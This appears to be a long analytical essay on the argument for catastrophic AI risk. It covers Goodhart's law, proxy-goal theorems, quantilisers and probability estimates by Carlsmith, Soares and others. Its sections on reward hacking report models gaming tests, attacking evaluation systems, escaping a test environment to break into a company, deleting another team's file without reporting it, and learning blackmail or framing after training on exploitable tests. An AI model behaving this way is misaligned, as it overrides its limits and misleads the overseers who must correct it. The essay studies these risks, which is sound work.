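Most importantly, researchers should vary whether the extra power helps. A model that takes it only when it helps with the current task is probably just pursuing that task. One that also takes it when it could help only with later work seems to have goals that outlast the task, which is closer to what the argument for catastrophe depends on. A model that takes useless power may value power for its own sake, or may have learned a bad habit. Researchers could also give models some goals that being switched off would help achieve.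 If a model still resisted being switched off, its resistance would be hard to explain as merely an attempt to finish its job.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have run part of this test with their useless shortcut, but the tasks were short and offered little power to gain. Going much further would be difficult. Uuk and colleagues point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, because a model that failed could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

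## Does pursuing an imperfect goal very hard end badly?

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so developers train AI systems on a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. Every proxy is slightly wrong. The argument for catastrophe needs a reason to think that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal would do enormous harm rather than just slightly less good.

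### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between exam practice (a hours) and everything else (b hours). The true value of the week is √(a·b), so pupils need some of both. The head teacher sees only exam results, so the proxy for that value is a.

| Exam practice (a) | Everything else (b) | Proxy | True value |
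|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Up to five hours, more exam practice raises both the proxy and the true value. Beyond that, moving from (5, 5) to (9, 1) raises the proxy from 5 to 9 but lowers the true value from 5 to 3. Shifting the final hour, to (10, 0), raises the proxy to 10 and lowers the true value to 0.

A proxy that is useful when a weak optimiser pursues it can therefore be ruinous when a strong one does. A proxy's success so far is only weak evidence that it will keep working when a more capable system pursues it.

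### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's goal mentions only some of them. Every feature uses up shared resources. The robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can. If it settles on a final state, every feature its goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could reduce that feature further and use the freed resources to improve its score.

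That isn't always a disaster. If the law guaranteed four hours a week for everything else, even the most relentless head teacher would stop at (6, 4), where the true value is 4.9. A second theorem gives the conditions for real ruin. Choose any level of well-being, however low. The robot will eventually push the person below it if:

- at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, and
- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

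The second condition tends to hold when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Without it, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete goal forever without ruining the person.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value to the designer is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and its goal counts only revenue and engagement. The true value can rise to 20, when all four are at 5, but it ends at 14.1, when diversity and well-being have reached zero. This leaves the designer about 12% worse off than without the system. Goodhart's law predicts that pursuing an imperfect goal too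 hard will do damage, but how much depends on the case.

The result also requires the goods to compete for resources. Suppose "everything else" happened at home and took no school time, so b stayed at 5 whatever the head teacher did. Raising a from 5 to 10 would then raise the true value from 5 to 7.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot leaves every omitted feature unchanged, and its goal values the remaining features correctly, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to apply because nobody has a complete list of the features the robot must leave unchanged.

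It is reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would compete with people for resources if it could always use more of them, but less reasonable if it is easily satisfied or still needs people's work.

People can also correct the goal along the way. A head teacher who started at (1, 9) could reward exam practice for a while and stop at (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the corrections. A superintelligence might act much too fast for people to react. It might also resist correction, since an agent with almost any goal has some reason to keep that goal.

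### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy can mention everything that matters and still misjudge some cases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. They study a common way of training chatbots, in which a reward model, trained on people's judgments, scores each answer. Developers don't fully trust these scores, so they also penalise the chatbot for straying from the behaviour of the original model. Training aims for the highest value of:

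average score − β · D, where D = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)], summed over every possible answer x

- P(x) is the probability that the newly trained model gives answer x.
- Q(x) is the probability that the original model would have given it.
- D, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the original.
- β sets how strict the penalty is.

The penalty fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that enormous errors are rare but much more common than they would be on a bell curve. Financial returns follow this pattern, unlike people's heights. Training can then make one hugely overrated answer slightly more common, which raises the average score a lot while adding very little to the penalty.

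The table shows two ways to raise the average score by about 10 points. The chance that the original model gives an answer overrated by t points is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Answer overrated by | How often the new model gives it | D, heavy-tailed | D, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1% of the time | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 points | 0.001% of the time | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

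If the errors have heavy tails, the new model can choose a more extreme error and gain its 10 points while staying arbitrarily close to the original. With light tails, the penalty stays at about 10.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, the score can rise without limit while the chatbot becomes no more useful than the original model. Despite the paper's title, this outcome is a waste of training, not a catastrophe. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the chatbot keeps improving as the penalty is relaxed.

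Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would score too highly, but the best they found, if given as 1% of answers, would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, with a D of about 13. This is reassuring, but light tails don't guarantee good results. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true quality fell when they optimised too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models' scores were related to quality, because whatever earns undeserved points may also make an answer worse.

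### Are human values fragile?

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the future. An AI that had every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated again and again.

Grace replies that setting a component to zero is an odd test of fragility. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. An AI that learned values from many examples would more likely end up with slightly too much of one thing and too little of another, and Grace can't think of a small difference like that that would be disastrous.

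Arithmetic supports Grace if an AI's errors are small for every outcome. Suppose it scores every possible outcome within 1 point of the correct value. However powerful the AI is, the outcome it likes best can then be at most 2 points worse than the best one available, because it could have overrated its choice by 1 point and underrated the best one by 1 point.

The usual reply is that learned values could be almost perfect in familiar cases and badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. If people reward an AI when a room looks safe on camera, it gets the same reward for a safe room as for a false picture of one. Keeping the room safe and making it look safe require the same behavior in nearly every example, but a system clever enough to tamper with the camera would act very differently depending on which goal it had learned.

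Producing a typical face is also easier than producing the most face-like image possible. If a program searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result usually doesn't look like a face, because the search finds the detector's mistakes. Imitating good examples would be safe, but people want a superintelligence to do things nobody has done before, such as curing diseases that are now incurable, so it would have no examples to imitate. An AI searching for the plan that scores highest on its learned idea of "good" might therefore find a plan that scores well but isn't good.

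This is a strong objection to training an AI by letting it search without limit for whatever a fixed reward model scores highest, but a weaker one to an AI that has absorbed human values and uses them to choose between plans. Someone who loves their friends doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger the feeling of friendship, and would be alarmed by a drug that did. An AI might similarly avoid plans that exploit its own mistakes, if it could recognise them.

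*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) provides something close to the example Grace couldn't think of. It describes an agent that has the right goal but also places a small value on a stepping stone towards it. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and takes 50 steps each time, so an agent that keeps pursuing it earns 2 points a step. If the stepping stone is worth 5 points a step, the agent will stay there and never reach the goal. A person who came to like money slightly for its own sake could go wrong in the same way. The example is artificial, and although the error is small at each step, it adds up because the agent keeps collecting the 5 points.

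Grace also mentions that a system might only pretend to have the intended goal until its developers release it, in which case the values it learned could be wrong by any amount. More examples wouldn't help, because the system would already know what they were meant to teach.

### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much developers would have to tell an AI about human preferences to make its goal safe. They consider fixed goals that depend only on outcomes. In their model, an agent that acts at random is harmless because serious damage takes skill. Their example is an AI that runs software for an electricity grid and has the goal of reducing outages. Most outages happen when safety systems shut equipment down, so the AI loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator that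 is supposed to check its work, leaving the grid at risk of a huge blackout.

Developers could correct that mistake once they had noticed it, but there might be too many others to rule out in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions:

information needed ≥ K / p

- K depends on how much better a safe outcome is than what an AI would produce by pursuing a random goal. It grows as safe outcomes become harder to pick out.
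- p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. If p is low, the developers must describe many safe outcomes, because the agent will be unable to reach most of them.

Suppose that an outcome counts as safe if it scores at least 0.5, and that pursuing a random goal yields a score of about 0.01. K is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, developers must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that developers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

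The theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People don't learn values that way. Someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds would be bad doesn't need to be taught that one in York would be bad too. If an AI could learn about broad kinds of outcome, and could bring about the most achievable kind half the time, p would be 0.5 and the minimum would fall to about 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that this sort of learning wouldn't help much, but their argument depends on assuming that an agent unable to reach one outcome can't reach any similar outcome either. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Grace, whose case depends on AI being good at learning from examples.

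### Cheating by current models

Current models do exploit imperfect measures. Scoring well without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* studied models in hacking exercises where they had to find hidden text, with rules on what they could attack. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules, for example by looking up the answer online or attacking the software that ran the test. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

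One task was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, and AISI concluded that the details of training mattered a great deal.

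In a more serious case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A high test score is about as harmless as a goal can be, yet the agents did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This is some of the best evidence that a modest goal can lead to harmful behaviour, though the harm was far from catastrophic.

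Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by a security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Cheating rates across 25 scenarios varied enormously:

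| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least often, so greater capability doesn't inevitably bring more cheating. But Goodhart's law applies to safety tests too. If developers trained their models to do well on this test, a low score might only mean that a model had learned what the testers look for. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to prevent this.

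### When cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on one kind of task might change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run.

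The model soon learned to cheat almost every time, and also behaved worse in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a human trader for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to give the model more money to manage.

A small change prevented this. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that hadn't learned to. Cheating against instructions probably teaches a model that it is the kind of system that does bad things, while cheating with permission doesn't.

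Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents. The model's answers expressed agreement with this view and defended it when challenged. But after the model learned to cheat, its overall misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The model's answers about cheating were therefore a poor guide to how further training would affect it.

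The effect isn't always so strong. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat at coding scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although a version of o3-mini sabotaged oversight more often. Another team repeated Anthropic's experiment and found no benefit from giving the model permission to cheat.

These results weaken Grace's assumption that a small mistake in training leads to a small mistake in values. Rewarding a model for wrong answers to programming problems made it more willing to blackmail people. But the results also show that the damage can depend on one sentence in the instructions, so developers may be able to prevent it if they know what to look for.

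### Trying less hard

If the danger comes from pursuing a proxy too hard, developers could build systems that don't maximise it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantiliser. It starts with actions that people trust, such as those a competent employee might take, and the probability that the employee would take each one. The quantiliser ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction, q.

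If q is 1%, the system can't be more than 100 times as likely as the employee to take any given action. For any q, expected harm can't be more than 1/q times what it would be if the system copied the employee. This is true even if the most harmful actions have the highest scores, and developers don't need to know which actions those are.

The table shows how much this safety reduces performance. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the scores of trusted actions follow a bell curve and that the employee causes a disaster in one task in a million.

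| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the employee's | Highest possible chance of disaster per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.9 | No limit |

Each tenfold cut in q makes the guarantee ten times weaker and improves the score by less than the previous cut did. Risk also adds up over many tasks. With a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster per task, a disaster would be more likely than not within 10,000 tasks. The guarantee also requires the system to choose whole plans at once. If it picked from the top 1% separately at each of ten steps, some plans could become 100^10 times as likely, and the guarantee would offer no protection.

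A quantiliser avoids the weakness that Kwa and colleagues found in the usual penalty, which limits how far a model moves on average but not how much more likely any one answer can become. In the earlier example, training raised the chance of an answer overrated by 1,000 points from one in a billion to 1%. A quantiliser with q at 1% couldn't raise it above one in ten million. But Kwa and colleagues also show a limit to choosing only actions above a required score. If errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, the chosen actions become no better on average than the original ones as that score rises.

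The best amount of effort is therefore somewhere in the middle, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They prove that an AI can do some good with even very little information about what people want, provided that developers choose the right proxy and limit the AI's optimisation enough. The theorem doesn't specify that limit. In the school example, the head teacher should stop at five hours, but someone who could see only exam results couldn't know that.

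Limited optimisation is least useful for tasks that people can't do. An employee might find a cure for an incurable disease in one attempt out of a trillion. A quantiliser would need a q of about one in a trillion to find it reliably, and the guarantee would then be worthless. Limited optimisation suits work that people already do fairly well, where a company could accept a somewhat lower score in return for safety. But a company that wanted the discoveries that make superintelligence attractive would have a strong reason to remove the limit.

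## How the steps combine into a probability

An argument can have an unlikely conclusion even if each of its steps is likely. If six independent steps each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%. The argument for catastrophe has about six steps, so someone who finds each one plausible still needs to work out how likely they are to all be true.

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated how likely each of his six premises was to be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that all six are true. The premises concern AI agents that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that understand what they could do with more power.

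| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
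| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put only 40% on the premise about disempowerment because $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from losing control permanently. He also expected smaller failures to give people some warning. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

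The result is very sensitive to the figures that go into it:

| Change to the 2021 figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| The first two premises become certain | 9.9% |
| The premise about alignment rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| The premises about alignment and disempowerment both rise from 40% to 80% | 20.6% |
| The premise about disempowerment falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| All six premises are at 90% | 53% |

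When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for every premise, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely than Carlsmith thought. But raising their probabilities to 100% without changing the others could be a mistake, because the later premises also depend on when powerful agents arrive. If they arrive in 2030 rather than 2065, people will have had much less time to learn how to align them.

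In the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher Rohin Shah reported putting in his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both men multiplied probabilities for the same six premises, and a different set might have given both of them a different result.

### Does multiplying understate the risk?

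Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he gave his own figures for a shorter version of the argument that Carlsmith had included in an appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful agents become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
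| Deployed misaligned agents disempower people, and this is a catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Expecting AI sooner accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and the premises about alignment and disempowerment account for the rest, so the two men mostly disagree about AI, not about how to combine probabilities. Soares thought nobody was close to mastering a system's inner workings well enough to make it reliably defer to people. He also thought an AI that could reason well enough would find some way to wipe out humanity.

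But Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, because he hadn't properly allowed for what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who splits a claim into many stages may be reluctant to give any of them a very high probability, so each extra stage lowers the final probability. They may also forget that the stages are correlated.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four together gives about 6%. But the probability that all four happen is about 33%, because if one step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the others will probably happen too.

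Multiplication still works if the estimator takes this into account. In the example, the right figures are 50% for the first step, then 82%, 89% and 90%, since each step that happens is more evidence that alignment is hard. Carlsmith tried to estimate each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, but people may find it difficult to imagine vividly enough that they were wrong about the earlier steps.

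A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, somebody might build a dangerous agent out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. People might also lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it. Four independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 34% chance of at least one catastrophe.

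Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, combines the steps needed to avoid ruin rather than the steps that lead to it. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% because he thinks several things must all go right. Humanity needs a plan for using advanced AI that stops anyone from destroying the world with it, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that can carry out the plan safely. If each had an independent 50% chance, all three would go right one time in eight.

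Carlsmith replies that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also restated the premises in reverse, as ways for things to go well, and again got 5%, though he admits that he was used to his original figures by then.

Even when the steps are correlated, the chance that all of them happen is never higher than the chance of the least likely one. If someone has good reason to think there is only a 2% chance that AI will ever be able to disempower humanity, the whole chain has at most a 2% chance. Other routes could add to that, but each needs its own evidence. Soares is right that careless multiplication can make the risk look too small, but this doesn't support a figure above 90% unless there is also good evidence that the things he lists are unlikely to go right.

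### Counting the ways to survive

Three philosophers have tried starting from survival instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
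- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The table shows how five imaginary people might estimate each story's chance of success, assuming, as in Carlsmith's method, that the earlier stories have failed.

| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
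|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that each story faces serious problems. A ban, for example, would have to hold worldwide even though every country would gain by breaking it. They conclude that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. To put the total risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau happens.

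These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years rather than the period to 2070, and the outcomes included are extinction, a drastic fall in population, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude cases where an AI takes over government but leaves people free in their private lives.

The four stories can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a system that the safety measures can't stop destroys humanity. They want people to be ready to push for a ban after an accident, but they don't suggest causing accidents or letting them happen.

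The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, well-aligned AI systems might keep the misaligned ones in check without people having to detect or disable anything. In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party. The list will leave something out, but if the friend doesn't come, the reason is probably on it.

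Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that this method begins by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways humanity could survive. Most people who estimate the risk begin with the opposite assumption and look for ways humanity could be destroyed.

The choice matters most to people who know the least about the steps. Someone with no idea about any of them might answer 50% to every question. They would then get a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% from his three-premise version. They would get 6.25% from the four survival stories and 87.5% from three things that all had to go right. These numbers reflect only how many questions there are and whether safety needs one success or several, not any information about AI.

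In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc of the research consultancy Arb Research disputes the case against alignment, arguing that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals, and some are far stronger than others, but we would want to hear about a specific mechanism, such as nuclear war, before concluding that they will destroy humanity. Svarc also argues, as Thorstad does, that an agent can want some power without doing whatever it takes to get it.

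Svarc also finds the evidence of failed alignment weak. One example that Cappelen and colleagues rely on comes from a study of models that learned the wrong goal. In that example, a model learned to ask the user at least one question before working out a sum, even when it already had all the numbers. The researchers had designed many of their examples to show the problem, and warned that these gave little evidence of how common it was.

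In reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they meant to show only that alignment might fail, not that it will. They add that countries are deterred by the damage their rivals could do, while people may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. An AI that people treated badly might also have stronger reasons to seek power. They also cite newer experiments in which models schemed against their overseers or pretended to have accepted new values.

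Svarc is right that none of this describes how a conflict would end in destruction. But the reply doesn't depend on such a description, because a moderate chance of failure is enough to produce a substantial risk. If Svarc's objections justified raising the moderate optimist's figure for alignment to the strong optimist's 90%, the total risk in the table would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%.

### What divides informed people

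The Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and worried experts together for a study published in 2024, to see whether they could resolve their disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes a project of this kind in which months of structured discussion led to little agreement. The participants differed mainly over forecasts and how AI would work, not over moral questions.

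Koçak and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public debate. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, and to sort the premises by type, including those that speakers seemed to take for granted. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for where the arguments contradicted each other.

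The table covers root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. If people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, the two columns would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
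| Values | 17% | 11% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one, but Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. More generally, pessimists tended to argue that a misaligned superintelligence would escape human control, while optimists tended to argue that there is no credible path to one soon, or that a designed system would lack the drives that evolution gave people.

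Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but extracting an argument is easier than judging exactly where it conflicts with another. Still, the result is consistent with the views of Carlsmith and Soares, who want much the same future but disagree about how hard it will be to achieve. Evidence could in principle narrow such a disagreement, though some of the most important predictions are about systems that don't exist yet.

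Surveys are less informative about reasons, and their answers depend on the wording of the questions. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5%. Another question asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause it. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, so individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that many answers were rough guesses. The survey also predates most of the progress that has since surprised forecasters.

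### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith gave 95% to his last premise, that permanent and unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but said he hadn't thought about it much. Someone might doubt it because they expect advanced AI to discover the right values, or to have happy lives of its own. Lowering this premise to 50% would reduce his overall 2021 estimate from 5.1% to 2.7%.

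The answer depends partly on what people lose. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three possibilities: domination, where AI holds illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where AI leaves people unable to build good lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, where AI takes away humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised and still have food, friends and interesting work.

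Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form of loss of control would be, though he notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. He also argues that the most radical forms would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

Incapacitation would be terrible by almost any standard. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge, because people might have good reasons to share power with AI systems, especially if the systems were conscious. Carlsmith accepts this, but wants people to make that decision deliberately and with a full understanding of the alternatives. If AI made the decision for them, they could live comfortably under its rule only as long as it allowed them to.
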